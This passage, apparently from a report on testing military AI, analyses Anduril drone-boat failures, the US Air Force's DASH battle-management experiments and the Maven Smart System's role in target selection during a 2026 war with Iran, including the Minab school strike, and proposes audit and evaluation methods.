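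The stated cause does not point to a learned model. An autopilot using the wrong aircraft weight can move the controls too much or too little, however good the higher-level tactical software is. A separate flight-limit monitor might have helped, but only if it did not rely on the same faulty calculation. Even then, an aircraft just above the runway has very little height to recover.

In August 2025, a mechanical problem damaged the engine of Anduril's YFQ-44A before a planned Air Force test flight, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation.

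### Thirty boats at once

The same investigation, The Wall Street Journal's *'We Do Fail … a Lot'* (2025), also reported a larger failure at sea. In May 2025 the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. Boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, stopping in the water where they could have endangered other vessels in the exercise. More than a dozen stalled, according to The Daily Upside. Military personnel towed the boats to shore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning.

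In a routine follow-up report seen by The Wall Street Journal, Navy personnel said company representatives had misguided the military. Four sailors added warnings unusual for such a document. The Navy said the exercise had been handled safely.

When an autonomous boat's software cannot determine what to do, idling is reasonable if the boat is alone on open water, but it can cause a collision among other moving vessels. That happened in July 2025 in a separate naval test off California with boats from two other companies, Saronic and BlackSea. One boat stalled, and another hit it and vaulted over its deck, according to Reuters. Testers therefore have to examine a safe mode in the surroundings where the system will use it, including its effects on everyone nearby.

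The May failure also shows why testers cannot rely on trials of one boat at a time. If each boat had a 5% chance of stalling, independently of the others, the chance of 13 or more of 30 stalling together would be less than one in a billion. A shared cause is far more likely, such as the same software receiving the same unacceptable instruction. Thirty successful trials with single boats might not reveal such a fault. A group of CCAs running identical software could also share a fault that single-aircraft trials miss, which is a good reason to fly them in larger groups before a war.

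Anduril responded to reports of this and other failures by writing "we do fail … a lot". Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* cites the company's explanation that more than 200 engineers carry out thousands of tests a year at six sites, and that the reported incidents are a small part of that work. In one example, the company paused a demonstration of its Altius drone because a software fault made the launch tube recoil dangerously. It fixed the fault, and the drone flew two days later. DroneXL (2025) quotes the company as calling failures, including those in Lattice, an "essential and unavoidable" part of development. Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, told Semafor that people look for ways to knock down a company that disrupts an industry.

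Anduril is right that frequent failures in early tests can be a sign of a healthy programme. A company whose tests never fail is probably not trying anything difficult. This defence is strongest for engineers' tests on closed ranges, where everyone expects and has prepared for failures. It is less convincing for a naval exercise with other vessels nearby, particularly if the sailors had been misinformed about the boats. Before such an exercise, operators need to know which inputs will make the boats stop, how to restart them and how many might stop at once.

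## Air Force experiments comparing planners with AI

Air battle managers watch a battle on screens, decide which targets or emergencies to deal with, and choose what to send in response. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments to test whether AI could help them decide faster. It called the series the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) and continued it in 2026.

The series uses a 2022 Air Force model that divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025). Each 2025 experiment covered one decision and lasted two weeks. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes the procedure. Battle managers first worked through a simulated battle with their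 usual tools to set a baseline. Software teams watched them, wrote AI tools to help them, and tried the tools in similar simulations while the battle managers commented. The host unit, the 805th Combat Training Squadron, then analysed the results.

| | DASH 1 | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month in 2025 | April | July | September |
| Decision | Which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Which available weapon best suits a target | Which sequence of actions, with what support, achieves the commander's aim |
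| Software teams | Four companies, one military team | Six companies, one military team | Six companies, one military team |
| Battle managers | American and Canadian | American | American, Canadian and British |
| Judges of the answers | An unnamed assessment team | Unnamed; an Air Force research unit collected data on the operators | Unnamed Air Force evaluators |

### DASH 1 and DASH 2

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) is the official account of DASH 1. Battle managers handled one scenario unaided, then a similar one with the new tools. The tools cut their average decision time to about a seventh. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the unaided battle managers did and produced three times as many valid solutions, and its errors were on par with theirs.

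If "on a par" refers to the error rate, the software also produced about three times as many wrong solutions. For example, if people propose ten actions and eight are valid, software with the same error rate that proposes 30 will produce 24 valid actions and six wrong ones, which someone has to identify.

The unaided run came first, so people may also have improved through practice. Practice is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain in speed within two weeks, but it matters more when comparing errors, because people who had practised before their unaided run might have made fewer mistakes than the software.

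In DASH 2, the tools had to match weapons to targets. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that they made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than people did, with comparable accuracy. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. About 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and the Air Force estimated that a single change to its algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

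Six thousand solutions to 20 problems averages 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read the options for one target. The tools ranked their recommendations, so battle managers would look only at the first few. The share of top-ranked options that were valid would therefore be a more useful measure than the total, but the Air Force has apparently not published that share.

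The published speeds also differ. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said machines made recommendations 16 times faster than people. Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the series, said the software took about eight seconds to produce ten plans, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that this is 120 times faster, or 400 times faster per plan. Ten plans is also only about three times as many as three, far from 30 times more. The software was clearly much faster, but none of these multiples reliably measures how much.

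### DASH 3 and the 97% figure

In DASH 3, people and AI tools made complete plans for both standard problems, such as an airstrike, and unusual ones, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the tools took under a minute and people took about 19 minutes. The evaluators considered 48% of people's options viable and tactically valid, compared with 97% for the best tools.

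Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) attributes the 97% to one company's tool. The other tools' scores are not public, so the typical tool may have done much worse. Even if a commander bought the best tool, it might not stay the best on new problems. The official account also gives no counts, so 97% could mean 970 valid plans out of 1,000 or 32 out of 33, which is consistent with a true rate as low as 84%.

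Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several other reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately given the battle managers problems outside their normal training, involving space, cyber and naval forces, and one hour to solve them. Some of the managers were junior, including one with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because the real networks and weapons data are secret, everyone used unclassified approximations. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people often forgot or misremembered it under pressure.

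The winning company had also put all the briefing data into a standard form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages for its software, presumably before timing began. In a war the data would change daily, and this preparation would add to the tool's time unless somebody automated it.

The 48% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how well experienced planners do familiar work. It may be a fairer estimate of how airmen would cope if a war suddenly required them to combine several services' forces, which the Air Force says it is preparing for. A tool that can process 20 pages without losing any details has an advantage there. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use and that producing a plan was one of 13 steps towards carrying it out.

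The public accounts mention no opponent who studied a plan and adapted to it. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such an opponent can matter, using 50 invented scenarios and a simple formula for battles. Plans won 92% of battles when the opponent made one randomly generated response, but 82% when the opponent chose the best of eight. The scenarios are too simple to predict how the DASH plans would do in a war, but the results suggest that judges should check a plan against several enemy responses before calling it valid.

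### Hallucinations and unworkable plans

Claude said some of the machine plans in DASH 2 were not completely viable. For example, Claude told The War Zone, the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from the sensor (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations in DASH 3.

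The two statements are compatible if a hallucination means an invented fact, such as a nonexistent aircraft. A plan that sends a real infrared weapon into cloud will fail even though it contains no hallucination. Even the best tool in DASH 3 produced invalid plans about 3% of the time, so the absence of hallucinations is weak evidence that a plan will work. Testers should count invented facts and unworkable plans separately.

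DASH 3 also cannot show that developers had fixed the weather problem. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people added its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed or a flight was late. A tool can respond correctly to a closed airfield without being able to work out that cloud will block a particular sensor.

Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who then commanded the host squadron, told DefenseScoop that some of the earlier errors arose because the Air Force had not given the tools any weather data. Human planners consider the weather without being told to. Before a planning tool goes into service, someone has to list such unspoken assumptions, and testers can help by including problems in which each one matters.

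### The 2026 experiments

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three decisions in one experiment, called MASH, so that one tool's output became the next tool's input. This is a harder and more realistic test, because a mistake about what to attack spoils every later step. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* describes six company teams and one military team, with members of the Space Force working beside Air Force battle managers for the first time.

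The battle managers also evaluated the tools while the developers sat directly behind them. Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier a task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they could complete five or six in that time. The team had also had a week's practice by then. In July, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was continuing and that early trends showed much faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, 2026).

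Another DASH ended in late July. Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) reports that its tools recommended actions against targets and generated plans. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Call 02 DASH* (2026) had offered companies at most $36,000 each and asked for prototypes to evaluate, not finished software. Henley's article of the same title as Air Combat Command's reports that a crew led by a Space Force member did baseline runs, then runs with the companies' tools, but it gives no speeds or validity rates. Ohlund said this experiment and later ones would focus on game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others do. That focus could introduce an adaptive opponent, which the 2025 accounts lack.

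### People, machines and teams

The headline figures from DASH 3 compare people alone with machines alone, but the Air Force intends people to work with the tools and make the final decision. It therefore also needs to know the share of valid plans when people use the tools, which it has apparently not published. That share cannot be inferred from the other two figures. In the traffic-light experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, for example, untrained people working with an AI did slightly worse than either did alone.

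Suppose battle managers review every machine plan. They reject two thirds of the invalid plans, but also 10% of the valid ones. They replace each rejected plan with their own, which is valid 48% of the time.

| Share of valid plans | With a weaker tool | With a stronger tool |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 48% | 48% |
| Machine alone | 70% | 97% |
| People reviewing the machine's plans | 76% | 93% |

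The same review improves the weaker tool's result by six points and worsens the stronger tool's by four. Of every 100 plans from the stronger tool, only three are invalid, but the battle managers reject almost ten valid ones. To improve that tool's result, they would have to reject fewer than 2% of its valid plans.

Testers need results for people alone, the tool alone, and the two together on the same problems. If the team does worse than the tool, for example, training could teach battle managers when to leave a plan alone. If the team does no better than people alone, battle managers may be ignoring the tool. Testers also need to count serious errors separately, because the few invalid plans might be the ones that hit a hospital or a friendly ship. A person who catches those may be worth several slightly worse plans elsewhere, so a good tool doesn't necessarily mean the Air Force should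 remove people.

### A better experiment

The organisers never presented DASH as a formal test. Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz of the host squadron told DefenseScoop that people go into a test expecting to pass, whereas his squadron goes into DASH expecting to discover new things. The results help the Air Force write requirements for software it may buy later, and two weeks with rough prototypes is worthwhile for that purpose. Deciding whether battle managers should rely on a finished tool would take a stricter experiment, though most of the changes would require few extra resources.

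The organisers would first freeze the software and bring in battle managers who had not helped to develop it. Each crew would solve some problems with the tool and some without it. A random draw would decide which problems and in what order, so that practice helped both conditions equally. The tool would also solve every problem without a crew. Crews should include experienced planners working on familiar tasks and airmen facing unfamiliar ones, with separate results for each group.

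Next, clerks would have to put the plans into one format, because a judge could easily recognise a machine's tidy list. At least two experienced planners from outside the programme would then judge every plan without knowing who had produced it. The judges would agree beforehand on what makes a plan valid. If they often disagreed about a plan, a difference of a few points between people and machines would mean little.

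The organisers would also plant errors in some of the tool's valid plans by changing one detail in each, such as assigning an infrared weapon to a target under cloud or relying on a tanker aircraft that is already busy elsewhere. This is safe because the battle is simulated. They would then count how many of the altered plans the operators accepted and how many unaltered good plans the operators rejected.

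Planted errors should be as subtle as real ones. Breaking Defense notes that the faults in DASH 2 took expertise to spot, and the battle managers did not always have that expertise. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part, told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. People may therefore be worst at checking the tool on the problems where they most need its help. Planting the same number of errors in air, naval and space plans would test this.

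The experiment would need many planted errors. If operators accepted six out of 20, the true acceptance rate could be from about 12% to 54%. If they accepted 60 out of 200, the range would narrow to about 24% to 37%, provided the errors were spread over many operators. The organisers can only plant faults they have thought of, so they should also count the mistakes the tool itself made that judges found but operators missed.

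### Rising trust

Operators' trust in the AI rose steadily during DASH 3, according to Henley. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen was sceptical at first but found that the tools were easy to use and saved time. She called some of their outputs "about 80% solutions" that were a good starting point, and said this had increased her trust.

More trust is useful if people had been rejecting good help. According to The War Zone, at least one pilot in earlier DARPA tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits switched the assistant off before it could help, convinced that it was dangerous. Nguyen also describes the output as something to check and improve, which is encouraging. But a tool can be fast and easy to use and still be wrong, and people who have spent two weeks shaping a tool with its developers may like it partly because they helped shape it.

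Without accuracy figures for the same people and tools, nobody can tell whether the increase brought them closer to calibrated reliance. DASH 3 was well suited to testing this because it had several tools of different quality. Ohlund said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that operators rotated during the experiment. If they used more than one tool, the Air Force could compare their trust in each with the share of its plans that were valid. Equal trust in the best and worst tools would be poorly calibrated, even if it was high.

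In future experiments, operators could estimate the chance that each plan is valid before they accept or reject it, and the organisers could compare these estimates with the judges' verdicts. The organisers should also show operators some of the options that the software ranked low, because an operator who sees only the first three of 300 options cannot notice that a better one is ranked 40th.

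## Maven Smart System in the 2026 war with Iran

The DASH experiments used simulated battles and unclassified data. In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, which the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury, American planners used AI to help choose real targets. Their main tool was Maven Smart System, a platform made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to find objects in drone video. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the platform had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. If Palantir is right that the number doubles every six months, it had about 80,000 a year later.

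### From an image to a strike

US Central Command, which ran the war, was already feeding 179 data sources into Maven in 2024. Object-recognition models search satellite images and drone video for things such as tanks and aircraft, and the platform draws a yellow box around each one. A person checks the label. If the object looks like a target, the user can select it, and another algorithm ranks the aircraft and weapons that could attack it, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The strike request then goes up the chain of command. Once a commander approves it, the user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

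Planners also load some targets from existing intelligence databases, so these targets never pass through a recogniser. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's 2024 reporting, describes blue outlines on the map around schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones. The outlines will be out of date if the records used to draw them are.

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, to the Pentagon's classified networks. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, explains in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that language models were speeding up the work around a decision, not finding targets in imagery, so Claude did not replace the recognisers. Language models can summarise reports, look for patterns in thousands of detections and suggest courses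 of action. Commanders can also use the combined system to list targets by type and rank them by importance, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

The recogniser, the language model and the people who approve strikes can each fail while the other two work well, so each needs its own test.

| Part | Typical error | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser | Labels a lorry as a missile launcher | New images with known contents, scored separately by terrain and weather |
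| Language model | Leaves out a report that a barracks is now a clinic | Files of documents with known facts and planted contradictions |
| Strike decision | An officer approves a wrong target | Realistic trials in which regular staff review a mix of good and bad targets |

Testers need to run trials of the whole process with out-of-date records in it, as well as scoring the recogniser, the language model and the officer separately, because all three can perform well and the target can still be wrong. Suppose the recogniser correctly labels a building, the language model accurately summarises a file that calls it a barracks, and the officer correctly applies the rules for attacking barracks, but the file is ten years old and the building is now a clinic.

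### Exercises with the 18th Airborne Corps

Maven's best-documented evaluation took place in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began in 2020. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied the exercises through interviews and by watching one of the smaller development exercises. Soldiers practised finding targets, filtering out unlawful ones, assigning firing units to the rest and attacking them. They started with basic simulations and ended by firing live rounds at practice targets.

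Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, so soldiers soon found out whether a change had helped. A separate company, MORSE, ran continuous tests. The corps sometimes gave two companies the same task and compared the results. Engineers from the companies worked beside the soldiers, teaching them to use the system and noting what frustrated them.

This arrangement had many of the features that GAO later recommended, and produced some good examples of calibrated reliance. When the weather changed, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse and worked with the developers to improve it. At other times they switched algorithms off because accuracy had fallen. They could do this because they used the system often and could see its mistakes on the screen.

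The main measure of success was targeting efficiency. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that AI cut decision time in an early exercise from as much as five hours to one hour. By 2024, a "target pass" took less than a minute, General Cogbill told C4ISRNET. Probasco reports that about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. The Army hoped that Maven would eventually help firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

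These figures are evidence that Maven saves a great deal of labour, but much weaker evidence that it helps people avoid wrong targets, because practice targets do not include a school that an old database still lists as a military base unless the organisers add one. More recent exercises have added new tasks. In Scarlet Dragon 26-1, for example, soldiers received targeting data through Maven while loading a rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft and unloading it, according to the Department of Defense.

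### Recognition rates from 2024 and earlier

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven predate the war. In tests Bloomberg reported in 2024, it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Its training data came mostly from deserts, and it did worse elsewhere. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against yellow dust. The models also had trouble with Ukrainian snow and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Manson says staff supporting Ukraine gathered new satellite images and had the algorithms retrained overnight.

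Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives a higher figure of about 80% accuracy on people, vehicles and buildings, a week after Project Maven first sent a recogniser to the Middle East in December 2017. The difference does not show that Maven got worse, because the tests used different images and objects.

The 60% figure is also a poor measure of how well analysts and Maven perform together. If both looked for the same 100 tanks, analysts would find 84 and Maven 60. Maven's 60 might all be among the analysts' 84, or they might include all 16 that the analysts missed. Together they could therefore find between 84 and 100 tanks, if the analysts accepted Maven's correct suggestions and rejected its false alarms. The published figures do not include the number of false alarms.

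Analysts also cannot review every image. A satellite company's technology chief told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Suppose 1,000 tanks appear in a collection of images and analysts have time to review only 5% of it. They would find about 42 tanks, while a recogniser that processed the whole collection and was right 60% of the time would find about 600. A mediocre recogniser can therefore be very useful for showing analysts where to look, even if it is much too unreliable to choose targets.

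CSIS reports that, by all accounts, Maven has improved dramatically since the 2023–24 exercises. That is plausible, since image recognition has advanced and the Pentagon has collected more data. But the Pentagon has apparently published no newer recognition rates, and outsiders cannot tell how well the models it used in the war worked on Iranian terrain.

### One thousand targets in a day

Central Command reported that it struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. Citing The Washington Post, Kane and Chaudhry write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" about that many. The number of targets struck is not a measure of how many the AI proposed, because a planner can use Maven to rank a site that intelligence staff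 identified years ago.

It does not show that the language model was essential either. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. On those figures, the older version could have handled the first day's targets.

The figure of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days comes from a White House statement of 8 April. It averages about 340 targets a day, far below the 5,000 that Manson mentions. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, repeated the figure in May and said the operation had "leveraged" Maven, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026). Some accounts call the targets "strikes", but hitting one target may take several weapons.

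The Pentagon also told Breaking Defense that classified use of Maven rose 89% from one month to the next, and that its language models processed about 20 billion tokens (short pieces of text) in one day. Both figures measure how much the system was used. The White House said all 13,000 targets were legitimate, while The New York Times and other media reported visible destruction of civilian facilities. Even if planners had chosen 99% of the targets correctly, 130 would have been wrong.

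### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other counts of the dead exceed 170.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. By 2017 walls separated it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff loaded the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day.

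Early accounts played down the role of AI. On 11 March, The New York Times quoted officials who blamed the mistake on human error and thought new technology was unlikely to have caused it. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials also blamed the old intelligence itself, the rush to prepare so many targets, and cuts to the teams that work to prevent civilian harm.

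Both accounts could be right. Nothing published so far indicates that a recogniser mislabelled the school or that Claude invented a fact about it. The AI may have done everything its developers intended, while people relied on it for a check it did not perform. Staff apparently took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, which is an error of omission. Patriot crews made a similar mistake when they believed their system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

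Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software had caused the strike. Two people familiar with its contracts said that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data, and that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contracts specify. Testers could easily have discovered this misunderstanding by asking staff which checks Maven performed and comparing their answers with the specification.

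Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no member of any such team reviewed the site. These reviews had been routine in recent years but were not compulsory. Bloomberg could not establish whether a review would have led to doubts about the school. At ten minutes per target, one person would have needed 167 hours to review the first day's 1,000 targets.

### What the inquiries have published

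The Pentagon has not released its report, although officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for several months. The claim that staff relied too much on AI therefore rests on anonymous officials rather than a published finding. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, sources said that advisers to Hegseth wanted to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it, which would not necessarily make the findings public.

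A United Nations fact-finding mission found in a September report that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission saw reasonable grounds to believe that the school strike and another, which killed 22 people in Lamerd, were war crimes. The White House rejected the findings and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

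### How long people had to review a target

In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, staff used Maven to do much of this work in several minutes, according to people involved in the Pentagon's review. That time does not include approving each target.

The pace of the strikes also does not show how long people spent reviewing each target. One thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people work in parallel, and planners chose some of the targets before the war. Twenty people working 12 hours each would have had about 14 minutes per target, and 200 people would have had almost two and a half hours. The Pentagon has apparently not said publicly how many people reviewed the targets, how long they took, or how it trained Central Command's staff to question Maven's output.

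After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some. The feature could prevent another Minab, but it could also make staff less careful. Suppose ten targets on a list have out-of-date records, and that analysts alone would catch nine and the software alone would catch eight. If the analysts stop checking because they trust the software, the number of missed records rises from one to two. If they keep checking as carefully, and their mistakes are unrelated to the software's, the two together will usually miss none. Testers need to measure how carefully analysts check records when the feature is on, as well as how many records it flags.

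### Why damage assessment is not enough

After a strike, analysts judge how badly the weapon damaged its target. This battle damage assessment shows whether the weapon hit what the crew aimed at, but not whether the crew should have aimed at it, so the missiles that destroyed the school in Minab would count as successful.

Suppose planners choose 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrongly, and weapons destroy 90% of both the rightly and the wrongly chosen targets. The damage assessment will list 900 targets destroyed, a success rate of 90%, with 45 wrongly chosen targets counted as successes. The reported rate would be the same if all 1,000 choices had been right.

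This can also corrupt later decisions. Klare writes that the system can review damage reports and automatically produce new target lists. A wrongly chosen building that survived the first attack could then be listed again. If developers used the same reports as training data and labelled every destroyed target a good choice, they would train the model to repeat its mistakes.

### Logs and random audits

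To find wrongly chosen targets, a force needs a record of each recommendation and decision. For every proposed target, the log should contain:

- the images and documents behind the proposal, with their dates
- the versions of the recogniser and the language model
- the proposal itself, its rank and any warnings
- what the reviewer opened, how long the review took, and the decision with its reason

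The log would record, for example, that an officer approved a site in six seconds without opening an image newer than 2016. A quick approval is not always careless, because the officer may have studied the site the day before. Staff who fear punishment may also write reasons that protect them instead of their actual reasoning. The log would still be far better than asking people months later what they remember.

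Auditors then have to compare a sample of decisions with what was really there. They should choose the sample at random, because examining only strikes that led to public complaints would miss errors in places with no surviving witnesses or no internet. They also need to include proposals that people rejected, to find good ones that were wrongly turned down, and areas where Maven marked nothing, to find missed targets.

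Ground truth is hard to establish in enemy territory, so some audits should take place before the strike. A separate team could investigate a random 5% of approved targets from scratch, without seeing Maven's output or the first team's conclusion. At 1,000 targets a day, the team would check 50. If each check took two hours, nine people on 12-hour shifts could do the work, and they could stop a strike when they found a mistake.

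Suppose auditors examined 300 of the 13,000 targets and found that six were wrong. The estimated error rate would be 2%, with a likely range of about 0.7% to 4.3%, or roughly 95 to 560 wrong targets across the whole campaign. Even this imprecise estimate would be much more than anyone outside the Pentagon knows now.

An audit of 5% of targets would have had a one in 20 chance of including the school in Minab. Audits measure how often errors occur and cannot replace a check of every target. For out-of-date records, that check could be a simple rule without AI, such as holding back any fixed site that nobody had examined on recent images.

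Auditors should count wrong proposals separately from wrong approvals, because the two can move in opposite directions:

| Per 1,000 proposals | Before an update | After an update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong proposals that people reject | 40 | 8 |
| Wrong approvals | 10 | 12 |

In this invented case, the updated model makes far fewer mistakes, but reviewers trust it more and catch a smaller share of its mistakes. A tester who looked only at the model would report a great improvement, even though reviewers miss two more wrong targets than before. Training the reviewers or giving them more time would address the problem, since further work on the model would not restore their attention.

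The auditors should not work for the office that runs Maven. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered the whole platform moved to its AI office. Soldier Systems Daily (2026) reports that this office was renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November. The office is also responsible for guidance on testing AI, so it would be judging its own product.

### When the language model changes

Maven uses Anthropic's language model, Claude. Anthropic refused to drop terms that barred the model's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a decision Anthropic is challenging in court, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of companies it allows to supply advanced AI on its most secret networks from one to eight, according to Kane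 and Chaudhry. With more suppliers, the Pentagon depends less on any one of them but has more models to test.

A change of model also affects the assistants that users have built in Maven. Users adjusted the instructions for these assistants until one model gave good answers. The same instructions may work less well with its replacement, and the person who wrote them may have moved to another post.

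The Pentagon's strategy calls for deploying new models within 30 days of their release, and its 2024 testing manual does not cover generative AI, so testers would have to prepare their own method in advance. They could start with a secret set of 500 target files with known answers. Some would contain contradictory reports, an outdated classification or a question about a base that does not exist. Others would repeat a file with its documents in a different order, because reordering them should not move a target from fifth place to fortieth.

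Both models would then process all the files. Suppose the old model gets 460 right and the new one 465. The new model might have corrected 25 of the old one's errors and made 20 new ones. The difference of five could easily be chance, but the 20 new errors are useful to know about, because instructors can teach users about them before the switch.

Next, testers could run the new model on live data without showing its answers to the people choosing targets, and have analysts examine the cases where it disagrees with the old model. A small group of regular users would then try it in an exercise with planted errors. The old model should remain available in case the new one fails, but this will not be possible if the Pentagon has banned the old model's supplier. Each unit that depends on a user-built assistant would need to keep separate test files for it.

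Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 test on which advanced models gave invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Answering such questions is a different task from summarising documents that a user supplies. The figures therefore do not estimate how often Maven's language model was wrong in Iran, but they are a good reason to include nonexistent bases in the test files.

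### The Pentagon's defence and its critics

Stanley told a conference in May that people and machines both make mistakes when they work alone, and that the Pentagon wants to combine them so that each catches the other's mistakes. Stanley also said the Pentagon was testing its algorithms diligently. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said AI helps leaders "cut through the noise" and decide faster than the enemy can react. Officials also value the speed because it gave Iran less time to rebuild its forces between attacks.

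Deadly targeting errors happened before Maven. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after people misidentified the target. A tool that puts all the evidence on one screen could prevent some such errors. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, estimates that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If commanders let staff use the time Maven saves to study each target more closely, strikes could become faster and more accurate.

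Critics mainly worry that commanders will instead use the time to attack more targets. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House worries that approval could become "a mere formality". Manson told GZERO Media that the process moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check it. Even a more accurate process can harm more civilians if it is used to attack more targets. For example, a headquarters that attacks 100 targets a day and chooses 2% of them wrongly makes two mistakes a day. If AI halves the error rate but lets the headquarters attack 1,000 targets a day, it makes ten. Defenders could reply that the war might end sooner, or that the force would eventually have attacked the same targets anyway, but neither claim can be tested by counting the targets struck.

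Kane and Chaudhry object that the Pentagon has not expanded its capacity to evaluate AI models as quickly as it has adopted them. They do not want it to stop adopting AI, and they consider many of the barriers it removed long overdue for removal. They also argue that poor testing defeats the purpose of rapid adoption, because operators learn to avoid a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified. Operators may do this when errors are visible, as soldiers in Scarlet Dragon did when they switched off failing algorithms. At Central Command, staff seem to have relied on the system instead, because nothing on the screen indicated that the record for Minab was wrong.

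Manson has asked the Pentagon for concrete examples of where its algorithms are reliable, where they are not, and when commanders decided not to use them. Some of this information would help an enemy, but the Pentagon could still publish how many targets it audited, how many proposals and approvals were wrong, and how long reviewers usually took. An enemy could do little with those figures, but outsiders could use them to judge whether people and machines were catching each other's mistakes.

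## AI-guided drones in Ukraine

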